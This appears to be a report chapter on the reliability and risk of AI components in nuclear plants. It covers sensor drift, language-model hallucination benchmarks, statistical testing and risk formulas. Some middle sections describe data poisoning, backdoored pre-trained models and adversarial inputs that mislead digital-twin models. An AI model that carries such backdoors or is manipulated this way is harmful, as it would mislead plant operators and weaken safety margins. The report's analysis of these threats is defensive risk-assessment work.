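Suppose a temperature sensor's readings normally scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 0.5°C, and the sensor starts to drift upward by 0.01°C a day. The drift alone would take about 150 days to trigger an alarm set to react when a reading is 1.5°C off. The average of 100 independent readings scatters by only 0.05°C, so an alarm on the average could detect a drift of 0.15°C after 15 days. This assumes that the true temperature is steady or known from another source. At a real plant, the temperature changes with the reactor's power and the season,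 and those changes can hide the drift.

*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for detecting unfamiliar conditions, includes a simulation of a machine whose behavior changes gradually, as it might when lubricant runs low. The early period looks almost normal, so detectors that look for sudden outliers miss the change, and methods that accumulate small deviations have an advantage. Meanwhile, any model that reads the sensor receives slightly false data. *Correcting Sensor-Induced Distribution Drift with Wasserstein Adversarial Learning* (2026) notes that sensor changes too small to matter in any one channel can still bias the estimates that software computes from the readings.

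Lim, Lee and Bang (2026), in *Validation-Gated Multi-Agent Governance for Online Adaptation of Thermal-Hydraulic Surrogate Models*, used real equipment to measure how distribution shift affects a learned model. Their test loop in South Korea has the main components of a pressurized water reactor, with an electric heater in place of nuclear fuel. They trained a model to predict the next 10 seconds of temperatures, pressures and flows from the last 60 seconds of measurements. The training data, a little over two hours long, covered normal operation, a power reduction and a simulated loss of electricity. They then tested the model in two situations outside the training data, one with an extra device for removing heat and one with a new schedule of power and flow.

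The unmodified model's error exceeded the warning level 56.8% of the time. Lim and colleagues warn that such a model can produce "smooth but physically inaccurate trajectories", which look much like correct ones on a screen. They also tried training the model further as new data arrived. In their best version, several AI agents proposed updates, which were accepted or rejected by fixed rules, and the figure fell to 35.8%. This is an improvement, but a model that exceeds its warning level that often is still a poor guide. If the new data come from a drifting sensor, continued training may also teach the model to treat the drift as normal, which would remove the discrepancy that could have exposed the fault.

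### Plausible false output

A language model writes by repeatedly estimating which word is likely to come next. It learns many facts in training because they improve these estimates. When it lacks a fact, it still produces a likely-looking word. For example, a model asked for the minimum flow through a certain pump may give a number of the right size, in the right units, that appears in no manual. Researchers call this a hallucination. Adelard says that developers generally cannot eliminate hallucinations from language models, so the surrounding system has to catch them.

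Hwang and colleagues tested an openly available model with 31 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) on 14 past NRC exams, using the same 80% pass mark that applied to human candidates. The model answered 51.94% of the questions correctly and passed none of the exams. After further training on nuclear questions, and with the ability to look up passages in engineering handbooks, it averaged 79.77% and passed eight. Most of the gain came from the training. That is slightly worrying for document assistants, which depend on looking things up, although a handbook probably helps more with a specific fact than with a physics problem.

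Larger commercial models would probably do better, but Hwang and colleagues chose a model that runs on a single workstation because plants often cannot send their documents to an outside server. The exam also covered only general principles, with no questions on emergency procedures or a particular plant's technical specifications.

Language models' accuracy also depends on the kind of question. *NuclearQAv2* (Yuchi, Kucer and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,239 questions written or generated from a nuclear engineering textbook. The models tested did well on yes-or-no facts and much worse on calculations. The gap may be partly artificial, because guessing gets about half the yes-or-no questions right, while at least some of the calculation questions required a number without any reasoning, though plant staff do sometimes want just the number.

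Neither test shows what a model does when a question has no right answer. If an engineer asks for the setting of the third relief valve at a plant that has only two, the model should say that there is no third valve, but a multiple-choice exam never requires this kind of response. *PS-HalluBench* (2026), a set of 200 handwritten questions about electric power systems, includes questions with false premises and questions that give too little information to answer. A similar test for nuclear documents would show more about a plant assistant than another exam score, particularly because people tend to stop checking a tool that is usually right.

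### Poisoned data and backdoors

Idaho National Laboratory studied deliberate attacks on nuclear uses of AI in two reports from December 2020. *Artificial Intelligence for Digital Security and Protections* (Sample and Eggers, 2020) lists 19 ways in which machine learning can fail. The list includes both attacks and accidents such as overfitting, distribution shift and incomplete testing, which is sensible because an attacker can exploit an accidental weakness.

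In data poisoning, someone adds or changes training examples so that the model learns to make mistakes. If a maintenance model's training records label a worn bearing "healthy", the model may later rate similar bearings "healthy". Sample and Eggers point out that an attacker can also corrupt a model with accurate data by changing its quantities and groupings. A crack detector trained on many examples of sound concrete and very few of cracked concrete may miss cracks, even if every label is correct. Careless data collection could have the same result, so an investigator might not be able to tell sabotage from a mistake.

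A model with a backdoor behaves correctly until a particular trigger appears, then gives an output that someone planted. Ordinary testing is unlikely to find the backdoor. If the trigger occurs in one of every billion ordinary inputs, a million random tests have about one chance in 1,000 of including it. The risk is greatest with pre-trained models, which a developer obtains from elsewhere and adapts with a smaller amount of plant data. According to Adelard, most commercial uses of machine learning start this way, often with little information about the original code or training data. Isolating the plant's network does not help if someone altered the model before the plant received it.

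Adelard still thinks pre-trained models can be justified in many lower-hazard uses, because they often perform better than models a plant could train from its own limited data. A plant that rejected them might replace a small chance of a backdoor with a much larger chance of overfitting.

The Idaho reports were cautious about how likely such attacks were. Sample and Eggers noted that researchers had demonstrated every attack on their list in academic settings, but that not all would work in practice, and that "none is considered higher than standard cyber security risks". In the companion report, *Vulnerabilities in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applications and Data* (2020), Eggers and Sample wrote that they had found no study ranking the cyber risk of attacks on AI. They thought such attacks were much less likely than simpler ones at the time, but expected them to become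 more frequent over the following three to 10 years. The reports are useful as a catalog of attacks, but their ranking was a judgment not based on measurements.

### Failures without symptoms

AI failures are often less obvious than a pump failing to start, which control room staff can see from a flow meter reading zero. Adelard uses medical terms to explain why. A *cause* is a defect in the data, algorithm or software that went undetected during development. It leads to a *pathology*, an unwanted behavior such as hallucination. The pathology may then produce a *symptom*, something in the output or on the screen that a person or another system can observe.

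A flaw in a learned system does not reliably produce a visible symptom. Suppose a maintenance model was trained on a narrow set of records and has overfitted to the sensors at one unit, so it responds to sensor hum instead of wear. If the model estimates that a pump will last 14 months when it will really last five, nothing on the screen will look wrong, because 14 months is an ordinary estimate, and the first symptom may be the pump's failure.

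To expose a failure like this, reviewers need to compare the model's output with something that does not share the failure's cause, such as a second sensor of a different type, a physics calculation, or the findings of an inspector who opens the pump. The model's own confidence score helps much less because it comes from the same training. Different kinds of software probably also need different checks. A program that sorts equipment into "healthy" and "faulty" cannot invent a reference to a manual, but it can consistently favor one answer, which a reviewer would notice only by comparing many results.

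Apparent symptoms of failure can also be false alarms. Adelard notes that a system may reach its goal in an unexpected way, and that its first steps can look just like a malfunction. An operator who intervenes may then interrupt a system that was working.

The chain is more useful for organizing an investigation than for strict classification. For instance, Adelard lists data drift as a pathology, although a drifting sensor is a change in the plant and the model may be working exactly as trained. Adelard calls for more research to build a proper list of pathologies and connect them to established methods of safety analysis.

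### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a learned model err. Eggers and Sample reproduce a well-known type of example from image recognition, in which changing each pixel by 0.005, on a scale from 0 to 1, makes a program misidentify the picture, though a person sees no difference.

Tiny changes can have such a large effect because they add up. If a model adds together 10,000 inputs, each with an error of one unit, random errors mostly cancel and typically leave a total error of about 100 units (the square root of 10,000). If every error pushes the total in the same direction, the total error is 10,000 units. Real models are more complicated, but the gap between random and chosen errors is often similarly large. A test with random sensor noise, like the one the simulated microreactor controller passed, is therefore very weak evidence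 of how a model would respond to a deliberate change.

It was unclear how much of the research on altered images would apply to plant models. An image has many pixels to alter, while a plant model may have only about 100 inputs, each with a physical range, and an obviously impossible reading would attract attention.

### The Illinois heat-exchanger study

In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (March 2026), Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues at the University of Illinois tested models of the kind proposed for digital twins, the running simulations that mirror a plant. They trained four neural models to predict pressure and flow in a heat exchanger. The learned models took about two milliseconds per case, while the conventional simulation took 45 to 90 minutes.

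Each of the four models received 102 numbers describing the incoming fluid and the heat along the wall, and predicted pressure and velocity at 3,977 points. The models trained on 1,236 simulations and were tested on another 310. By the usual standard they performed about equally well, with average errors of 1.3% to 1.5% on the normal test data.

The researchers then searched for altered inputs that would make each prediction as wrong as possible. They could change only a few of the 102 numbers, and each new value had to lie within the normal operating range. They counted an attempt as a success if the prediction moved by more than 30%. The table shows the results for three altered inputs, with letters in place of the models' names.

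| Model | Error on normal data | Cases moved by more than 30%, chosen changes | Same, random changes | Effective number of sensitive inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5% | 94.5% | 1.0% | 4.4 |
| B | 1.5% | 25.2% | 1.9% | 1.0 |
| C | 1.3% | 22.6% | 0.0% | 31.3 |
| D | 1.3% | 13.1% | 0.3% | 31.9 |

Models A and D had nearly the same accuracy on normal data, but A was about seven times as easy to mislead. Measuring accuracy therefore did not reveal this difference. Ordinary noise testing would have missed it too, because random changes almost never misled the models. More tests of the same kind could not cover every case either. Even if each of the 102 inputs could take only two values, there would be about 5 × 10³⁰ combinations.

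### Concentration and size

Roy and colleagues explain the differences with two factors: how concentrated a model's sensitivity is, and how large it is. The sensitivity of an input is how far the whole prediction moves when that input changes slightly. Writing sᵢ for the sensitivity to input i, they measure concentration by

effective number of sensitive inputs = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₀₂)² / (s₁² + s₂² + … + s₁₀₂²)

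This number is 1 if only one input has any effect and 102 if all 102 have the same effect. A low number means that an attacker can exploit most of the model's sensitivity by changing very few inputs. The second factor matters because concentration does no harm if even the most sensitive input barely changes the prediction.

Model B's sensitivity is the most concentrated of the four, but B was much harder to mislead than A. Roy and colleagues attribute this partly to B's low average sensitivity. This is doubtful, since the average is low mainly because almost all of B's inputs have practically no effect. If the sensitivities are combined as in the mathematical part of the study, by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, the published averages give similar totals for all four models, roughly 0.03 to 0.04. The overall size of the sensitivity then explains little of the difference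 between the models, and its concentration explains most of it.

The researchers' more convincing explanation for model B is that it builds every prediction from 32 fixed patterns taken from the training simulations, which limits how strange the result can be. Its largest error was 37%, against 63% for model A. With one altered input, B was the easiest of the four to mislead, at 24.5% of cases against 17.1% for A. Altering more inputs made B hardly any worse, while A got rapidly worse. The two-factor measure is a reasonable warning sign before deployment, but it would not replace a direct test.

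### How much the result proves

Roy and colleagues report that every successful change to a single input passed a standard output check, which raises an alarm if a prediction lies more than three standard deviations from normal. But single changes succeeded in only 9% to 25% of cases at the 30% level. With three changes, at most 28% of the successes passed the check for any model, and none did for model A, so a simple alarm would have caught the failures behind the 94.5% figure.

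The altered inputs were also less ordinary than they seem. In the training simulations, the heat along the wall always follows the same smooth curve, scaled up or down. Changing a few points on that curve creates a shape that is absent from the training data, even if each value is normal by itself. Distribution shift therefore partly explains some of the failures. Roy and colleagues argue that standard checks on combinations of inputs would usually miss the changes, but their calculation assumes that the inputs vary independently, when those along the wall vary together. A check that compared neighboring values might do considerably better.

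A more basic problem is that the study's "error" is how far each prediction moved from the model's own earlier prediction. The study did not run the physics simulation on the altered input, so if the real flow would also have changed, part of the movement was correct. Roy and colleagues prove that an accurate model must share the sensitivities of the system it imitates. The random tests do not show whether the movement was error, because three inputs chosen at random will usually miss the few that strongly affect the result, in the physics as well as in the model.

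*Beyond Uniform Sampling* (Roy, Chakraborty and Alam, 2026), a follow-up in April, used the better measure, comparing each prediction with the physics solver's answer to the same altered input. It tested a much simpler problem, a standard equation for fluid motion in one dimension. A normally trained model had an error of 3.27% on clean inputs and 12.15% on altered ones, so the weakness remained under this measure. Adding training examples at the model's weak points and filtering its inputs reduced the error on altered inputs to 0.83%.

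That last error looks too low, because it is below the improved model's 1.21% error on clean inputs. The search for harmful changes could always have left the inputs unchanged, so on the same test cases the worst-case error cannot be smaller than the clean error. Either the search missed the worst cases or the two figures come from different cases. The researchers call the results preliminary, report only single runs, and used the same search method to find weak points for training and to test the finished model. They have not yet tried the defense on the heat exchanger.

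All of this concerns simulated equipment and research models. The March study assumes that an attacker can already change sensor data before the model reads them. At a nuclear plant, that would already be a serious breach and might give the attacker more direct ways to do damage. The study also did not measure consequences at a plant. Its models predicted pressure and velocity but not temperature, and nothing acted on their output, so a 30% error in the study cannot be converted into a loss of safety margin or a higher chance of core damage.

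## Can the chance of an AI failure be given a number?

To assess risk, engineers need to know how often a system will fail, which they cannot work out from a list of its weaknesses. In 2024 the CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC wrote that "no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component".

The chance of an AI failure can be estimated from a test. If a crack detector makes 80 mistakes on 1,000 labeled photographs, its error rate is about 8%. It is harder to show that this rate will hold in a working plant, and that it can be low enough for a safety system. Research from 2025 and 2026 helps with applying test results to real use, but it helps much less with demonstrating the very small failure probabilities that safety systems require.

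The number of known faults in a system is not enough to determine how often it will fail. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, cites a classic study of nine IBM software products, in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years. Removing 100 such faults prevents one failure every 50 years, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents ten times as many. The probability of failure therefore depends on how people use a system as well as on its faults.

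### Counting demands without a failure

Nuclear engineers already have a statistical test for software that acts on demand, such as a protection system that must trip the reactor when pressure gets too high. They simulate many demands and check the response to each. If the software fails each demand independently with probability p, it passes n demands in a row with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

To claim with confidence C that the failure probability is below p, the engineers need enough tests that software as bad as p would rarely pass them all:

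(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms gives the number of tests. The inequality changes direction because ln(1 − p) is negative:

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

To show with 99% confidence that a system's probability of failure per demand is no higher than p, it must pass 4,603 test demands without a failure for p = 0.001, and 46,050 for p = 0.0001. For small p the number is close to 4.6/p, so showing a probability ten times lower takes about ten times as many tests.

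*A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2020) describes how engineers used this method at Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant. They put the final version of its computer-based primary protection system through 5,000 simulated demands to support a claim of one failure in 1,000 demands at 99% confidence.

The 99% means that software with a failure probability of 0.001 or worse would pass the test at most 1% of the time. It is easy to misread as the chance that the software is good enough. The difference matters if a developer tests many versions and keeps whichever one passes. With 100 unacceptable versions, each with a 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 63%. This is a greater danger with learned models, because retraining easily produces new versions.

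### British limits on software claims

ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for the regulator's inspectors, strongly recommends statistical testing. It also limits the claims a plant can make for a system, based on the system's safety class. The table combines those limits with test numbers from the formula.

| Claimed probability of failure on demand | Failure-free tests, 99% confidence | Failure-free tests, 50% confidence | Place in the guidance of ONR |
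|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 44 | 7 | Initial claim for class 3, the least demanding |
| 1 in 100 | 459 | 69 | Limit for class 3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,603 | 693 | Limit for class 2 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 46,050 | 6,932 | Limit for class 1 |

Inspectors expect 95% to 99% confidence when they judge the system itself, but 50% may be enough for a probabilistic risk assessment, which normally uses best estimates.

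The limit of 1 in 10,000 applies to any single computer-based safety system, although ONR accepts that better software engineering may eventually justify a lower figure. Some safety functions must be more reliable than that. A 1997 report from STUK, the Finnish nuclear regulator, cites a requirement that reactor trips fail less than once in 100,000 demands. Proving this at 99% confidence would take 460,515 tests.

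Plants reach such figures by combining systems. The target at Sizewell B was one failure in 10 million demands, typically reached by multiplying 1 in 1,000 for the primary protection system by 1 in 10,000 for the secondary one. The argument relied on the secondary system being simple hardware. ONR considers it an open question whether anyone can show that two complex computer systems fail independently enough to justify multiplying their failure probabilities.

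The estimated chance that two programs both fail depends heavily on whether their failures are assumed to be independent. Suppose either of two different programs can trip the reactor, and each passes 4,603 tests. Multiplying the failure probabilities estimated from those tests gives a 1 in a million chance that both fail. Bishop and Povyakalo's method, which doesn't assume independence, gives about 1 in 2,000. The smaller number would be particularly hard to justify for two learned models trained on the same data.

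A plant also needs more than passed tests to justify a low failure probability. ONR advises inspectors to accept a probability no better than about 3 in 10 when there is no robust justification. To claim a lower one, a plant needs evidence of careful development and an independent examination of the finished product, normally including its source code. Several nuclear regulators also reject reliance on testing alone in a common position that ONR publishes. A learned model's source code would reveal little about its behavior, so a learned protection system could pass 46,050 demands and still not qualify for a claimed failure probability of 1 in 10,000.

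### Realistic and independent demands

The formula does not depend on how the software works internally, so it applies to a learned model as well as to any other program. But its conditions are hard to meet. Bishop and Povyakalo list the conditions given in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics: the test demands must have the same distribution as real ones, the tests must be independent, the testers must be able to detect every failure, and there must be more than 100 tests, with no failures.

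Realism is the hardest condition to meet, because reactors have had few accidents and the test data come mostly from simulators. In *Development of A Statistical Testing Approach for Quantifying Safety-Related Digital System*, Chu, Varuttamaseni and colleagues (2017) show how much work a realistic test takes. They tested a conventional digital control system for an experimental loop at the Advanced Test Reactor in Idaho. They took accident sequences from the reactor's risk assessment and used a physics model to calculate the resulting pressures, temperatures and flows. They used thirteen further probability models to vary when and how components failed.

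Conventional protection software compares a few readings with fixed limits, so a simulated accident can test it as long as those readings are roughly right. A learned model can respond to any pattern in its input, including one that the simulator adds or leaves out. If a model relies on electrical hum in a sensor, for example, tests with clean simulated signals reveal little about its behavior in the plant.

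According to NRC research, one system may have different failure probabilities in different accident sequences, since each sequence uses a different part of the software. The average across sequences could be low even if the system has a high failure rate in the rare sequence where it matters most.

Demands missing from the tests also limit what testing can prove. Suppose 1% of real demands are of a kind that nobody thought to simulate. The system might fail every one of them, so passing tests on the other 99%, however many, cannot by itself show that the chance of failure per demand is below 1 in 100. With ordinary software, an engineer can inspect the code and argue that the missing demands would trigger the same response. An engineer can rarely make that argument from a learned model's internal numbers.

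Less obviously, tests can also lack independence because they are variants of the same few accidents. A tester could generate 46,050 demands by adding slight noise to 50 simulated accidents. If the model responds in the same way to every variant of an accident, the tester has in effect run only 50 tests. At 99% confidence, these support a failure probability of about 9%, rather than 0.01%. Zhao warns that 2,000 responses from a language model can similarly contain far less information than 2,000 independent trials, because earlier answers in a conversation affect later ones.

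### Recognizing a failure

A protection system is easy to grade because the tester knows that each simulated accident should trip the reactor. For a crack detector, the tester depends on someone's labels. For a document assistant, someone has to read the answer. Zhao cites a study in which people overlooked some errors made by language models, especially on difficult questions.

If reviewers miss half of all failures at random, the tests support a failure probability about twice the calculated one. If they consistently miss one type of failure, more tests reviewed in the same way will not reveal it.

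Statistical testing is harder to apply to a controller that runs all the time, because the method counts separate demands. ONR considers it suitable only for demand-based systems. A controller's failures are more naturally measured per year. If failures occurred at a constant rate, showing with 99% confidence that they happen less than once a century would take about 460 years of failure-free operation. Running many copies at once could accumulate those years quickly, but only in simulation.

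### Retesting after an update

When protection software fails a statistical test, engineers correct it and restart the test from zero. Bishop and Povyakalo describe such restarts as exceptional, but they are likely to be routine with a learned model, since every repair means retraining.

At one minute per simulated demand, 46,050 demands take 32 days on one test rig. More rigs would shorten this, but the developer also needs new demands for each version, since a model retrained on the cases it failed may do well on them without having improved elsewhere. Statistical methods can carry some evidence from one version to the next, but they require a reason to think that the versions behave alike.

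The three regulators warn that test results "can quickly become obsolete" when a system adapts in use. Adelard points out that if a model keeps learning during operation, the developer would have to show that every possible change is safe. It considers this infeasible in most cases and mainly discusses models that stop learning before installation. Test results for these models stay relevant for longer, but can still become outdated as the plant changes.

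It can also be unclear what counts as a new version. Zhao includes a language model's standing instructions, filters and document search in the system under test. By that standard, adding a manual to a document assistant's library could invalidate some earlier results, even if the model itself hasn't changed.

### Attackers do not choose at random

Random tests measure how often failures occur by chance. A model with a backdoor, for example, can have a tiny failure probability in ordinary use and still fail every time for an attacker who knows the right input and can supply it.

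The Illinois heat-exchanger study found a large gap of this kind between random and deliberately chosen changes. So no number of tests with random demands can supply the vulnerability term in a security assessment. Zhao therefore treats reliability and security as separate claims that need separate evidence.

### Confidence scores

Many learned models attach a percentage to their answers, such as "healthy, 99%". It is tempting to subtract this from 100% and call the rest the failure probability. In a typical classifier, though, the percentage comes from a formula that converts the model's raw outputs, z₁, z₂ and so on, into positive numbers that add up to one:

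score for answer i = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + …)

With two possible answers and raw outputs of 5 and 0, the scores are 99.3% and 0.7%. The formula produces such scores for any input, even readings from a disconnected sensor. A high score means that the model strongly favors one of the available answers, but not that there is good evidence for it.

Developers can calibrate the scores so that answers scored 99% are right 99% of the time. If that held in the plant, the model's error rate would equal the average gap between its scores and 100%. But calibration needs test cases with known answers, and it lasts only while new cases resemble them. Checking a claimed 99.9% to the standard used for protection software would still require 4,603 correct answers in a row. The scores are more useful for picking out individual cases that a person should check.

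Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* that even careful estimates of uncertainty for individual inputs do not capture how reliable the system will be in operation.

### Weighting tests by expected use

Their own method, HIP-LLM, starts from an operational profile, which is a list of the types of demand a system will face and how often each will occur. Without the statistical refinements, the calculation is

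failure probability = sum over types of (share of demands × failure probability for that type)

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on two sets of reading questions. It answered 90.9% of the yes-or-no questions correctly and 55.2% of the multiple-choice questions from high school exams. These scores imply a failure rate of about 13% if a tenth of a user's questions resemble the exam questions, and about 41% if nine-tenths do.

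These figures are better as an illustration than as a measurement. The researchers assumed the mixes of questions instead of observing real users. In describing the exam results, they also rank a different model, Claude Haiku 3.5, as the least reliable of four, but their table gives it the highest score. Whatever the correct scores are, the chance of failure still depends on how a model is used. The same applies to a plant assistant that is better at finding procedures than at calculating flows.

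Weighting also allows a tester to concentrate on rare cases. Suppose accidents make up 1% of real demands but half of the tests, and a model fails 4% of the accident tests and 0.1% of the others. The raw failure rate in testing is about 2%, but the rate in use is

0.01 × 0.04 + 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0014

or 0.14%. The correction requires a good estimate of how common accidents are, which a plant can partly take from its risk assessment.

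Zhao adds that the tests should cover the different ways people make the same request. One study he cites found that changing only the format of a prompt could shift a language model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Asking a plant assistant only one carefully worded version of each question would therefore test it poorly.

The standards in this research are still much less demanding than those for reactor protection. In Zhao's example, the goal is to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 2.5% of a customer-service model's conversations end in a serious failure. The formula for failure-free tests gives 119 conversations as enough for this, compared with 46,050 demands for the most reliable protection software. Zhao presents the full approach as a research program and says it has not yet been validated as a whole.

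### Adding prior beliefs

Bayesian methods combine test results with what an assessor believed beforehand. In a simple version, the belief takes the form of imaginary tests. Someone who expects a 10% failure rate, as firmly as if they had seen 30 tests, begins with three imaginary failures in 30. The estimate is then

(imaginary failures + real failures) / (imaginary tests + real tests)

Assessors may start with different beliefs, so Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use a range of starting beliefs and report a range of results. In one of their examples, the assessor expects the model to be right 80% to 90% of the time, and holds that belief as strongly as if it were based on 30 to 100 observations.

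With those beliefs, the simple formula gives an estimate between 5.7% and 10% for 10 failures in 200 tests, and between 0.3% and 1.8% for no failures in 1,000 tests. In the second case, the upper figure is six times the lower one, and the whole difference comes from the starting beliefs. That case is typical of safety equipment, which rarely fails. Bayesian methods show how much an estimate depends on judgment, but they cannot make up for the missing data.

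HIP-LLM also estimates the chance of completing a series of future tasks without failure, which may be more useful to a plant. A maintenance model that is right 99.9% of the time has only a 37% chance of rating 1,000 pumps without an error, assuming the errors are independent. HIP-LLM assumes each task begins in a fresh session, so it does not directly suit an AI agent that remembers earlier work.

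### From a model's errors to a system's failures

A risk assessment needs the failure probability of a whole system, and a model's error rate is only one part of that. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) connects the two for an emergency braking system that looks for a sign in a series of camera images. It treats each missed sign as a random failure with a fixed probability and enters the result in a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine.

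Suppose the system must detect the sign in at least three of five images, and the model misses it in 10% of them. If the misses are independent, the system fails 0.9% of the time. If glare spoils all five images whenever it spoils one, the failure rate is 10%. Consistent failure is the paper's worst case, and it is a serious possibility with learned models because they tend to make similar errors on similar inputs.

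*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to groups of AI agents. It estimates each agent's probability of failure on demand for each type of task, then combines the estimates according to how the agents work together, allowing for uncertainty about expected use.

A probability of AI failure needs a description of the failure it covers. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) argues that reliable agents must fail predictably as well as perform well, and cites nuclear risk assessment as a field that models each way of failing. A valve that sticks shut and a valve that opens unexpectedly can cause different accidents, so analysts give them separate probabilities. For an AI component that can be wrong in many ways, analysts would likewise need to split an overall error rate of 1% by type of error before they could use it.

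### Bands instead of exact probabilities

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) argues that estimating the chance of failure by combining the failure rates of a system's parts works poorly for modern AI, because a neural network has no comparable parts and updates can change how it fails.

In their framework, assessors look for hazards by examining an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge and the actions it can take. They trace how each hazard could lead to harm, then estimate its likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude. They record the evidence and assumptions in a workbook, which combines the estimates into a report card.

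This is a sensible way to organize judgment when nobody has failure data, and it lets critics see which assumption to challenge. But the bands are not as well supported as a failure rate from 46,050 tests. The choice of value within a band one order of magnitude wide can also change an accident estimate by a factor of ten, possibly enough to decide whether a design is acceptable.

The framework also has a different target, mainly harm to society from general-purpose AI, which Wisakanto and colleagues compare to a control system that could rewrite its own logic during operation. A frozen model that sorts pumps into "healthy" and "faulty" cannot do that. Testing such a simple component directly should give a better estimate than a broad band.

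### Unsolved problems in AI risk modeling

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026) reports on a workshop with 22 experts. It concerns catastrophic misuse and loss of control of advanced AI, so its conclusions apply only partly to plant software, but several of the problems are familiar from nuclear uses.

One difficulty is how to combine different kinds of evidence. Test scores, incident records and expert opinions each have gaps, and the field has no settled way to select and weigh them. The experts also disagreed about how detailed a risk model should be, since more detail requires more data. Five uncertain quantities can have 10 correlations between pairs, and 10 quantities can have 45. Most current models assume there are no correlations, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified.

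Incomplete coverage may be a more serious problem. If analysts model only some of the ways harm could occur, their total is a lower bound on the risk. Such a figure can help compare two safeguards, but it is a poor basis for declaring a system safe, because that requires an upper bound.

Expert judgment could fill some of the gaps, but few people know both AI and the relevant field well enough. Some researchers have tried using language models in place of experts. Jackson and colleagues see promise in this but warn of circularity, because the estimate comes from the same kind of system as the one being assessed.

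Validating a risk model is even harder, because the catastrophes considered at the workshop have not happened, whereas a flood model can be checked against past floods. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of the model separately and checking how much its results change with its assumptions. Nuclear analysts also have few core damage accidents to check their models against, but they can check their figures for pumps and valves.

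The experts did not agree on how often to update a risk model. They generally favored updating it when the evidence changes, such as after the release of a much more capable AI system, and not only on a fixed schedule. This is easier for a plant with a frozen AI model because its staff decide when the software changes, but they still have to notice when aging equipment has made the old test demands unrealistic.

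## How are consequence and vulnerability combined?

Analysts usually multiply the likelihood of a failure by the harm it would do. For an AI component, the harm is often fairly clear but the likelihood is not. For a deliberate attack, the likelihood may even change because someone has estimated it.

### Two formulas

In 1981 the American risk analysts Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick defined risk as the answer to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and how bad would it be? The full answer is a list, with a likelihood and a consequence for every accident sequence. Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, give the usual way to condense such a list into one number:

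R = f₁c₁ + f₂c₂ + … + fₙcₙ

Here f is how many times a year a sequence occurs and c is the harm it causes each time. If core damage counts as one unit of harm and everything else as zero, R is the core damage frequency (CDF).

Condensing the list into R loses information. Adelard points out that replacing one large vehicle with several small autonomous ones reduces the harm from any single crash, but may achieve little if one fault makes them all crash. Suppose there are 10 small vehicles, each with a 1 in 100 chance of crashing and one unit of harm per crash. The expected harm, R, is 0.1 units whether they crash independently or all together, but the chance of all 10 crashing at once is 1 in 10²⁰ in the first case and 1 in 100 in the second.

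Nuclear regulators avoid part of this problem by tracking a second number, the large early release frequency (LERF). LERF is an estimate of how often an accident would release a lot of radioactive material before emergency measures could protect people nearby.

The usual formula for attacks has three factors:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat is the probability that someone attempts an attack, and vulnerability is the probability that the attempt succeeds. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance each year that someone tries to feed false readings to a monitoring tool, and a 1 in 4 chance that the attempt works and leads to a reactor trip. If one trip in a million leads to core damage, the attack adds 1 in 40 million per year to the core damage frequency.

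Mathematically, the risk of an attack is another term in the accident sum, with threat × vulnerability as the frequency. Unlike a pump's failure rate, however, this frequency can change because someone calculated it, since an attacker may read the calculation and change plans.

### An AI that cuts turbine maintenance

The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC give an example of an AI tool that reduces turbine maintenance and so causes extra reactor trips, but they attach no numbers to it. The numbers used here are invented.

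Suppose trips rise from 0.5 to 0.8 a year, and the conditional core damage probability after a trip is 10⁻⁶, or one in a million. The CDF then rises by

(0.8 − 0.5) × 10⁻⁶ = 3 × 10⁻⁷ per year

Now suppose the plant also lets this AI reduce maintenance on the backup cooling pumps, and the conditional core damage probability becomes 10⁻⁵. The rise is

0.8 × 10⁻⁵ − 0.5 × 10⁻⁶ = 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ per year

which is 25 times larger. Most of it has little to do with the turbine. If trips had stayed at 0.5 a year, the weaker cooling would still have added 4.5 × 10⁻⁶. The extra trips at the old probability add 3 × 10⁻⁷, and the remaining 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ arises because the extra trips are now more dangerous too. Two analysts who studied the turbine and the pumps separately and added their results would miss that last part, more than a third of the total.

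### What counts as a small increase

The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174, revised in 2018, sets thresholds for judging increases like these. It covers changes to a plant's licensing basis, roughly the requirements and commitments under which the plant operates.

| Increase in CDF per reactor per year | NRC's usual response |
|---|---|
| Below 10⁻⁶ | Considers the change, normally without a calculation of total CDF |
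| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | Considers it only if total CDF is reasonably shown to be below 10⁻⁴ |
| Above 10⁻⁵ | Does not normally consider it |

The thresholds for LERF are ten times lower. The extra trips alone fall in the lowest band, and the version with weaker cooling falls in the middle band. Turbines are not normally safety-related equipment, so a plant might never ask the NRC to approve a change in how it maintains them. In this example, the guide is therefore more a point of comparison than a legal test.

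The NRC describes the boundaries as indicative and compares them with mean values. Using the mean makes a big difference when nobody is sure what the AI affects. Suppose analysts are 90% confident that the software has no influence on backup cooling. The mean increase is

0.9 × 3 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 1.0 × 10⁻⁶

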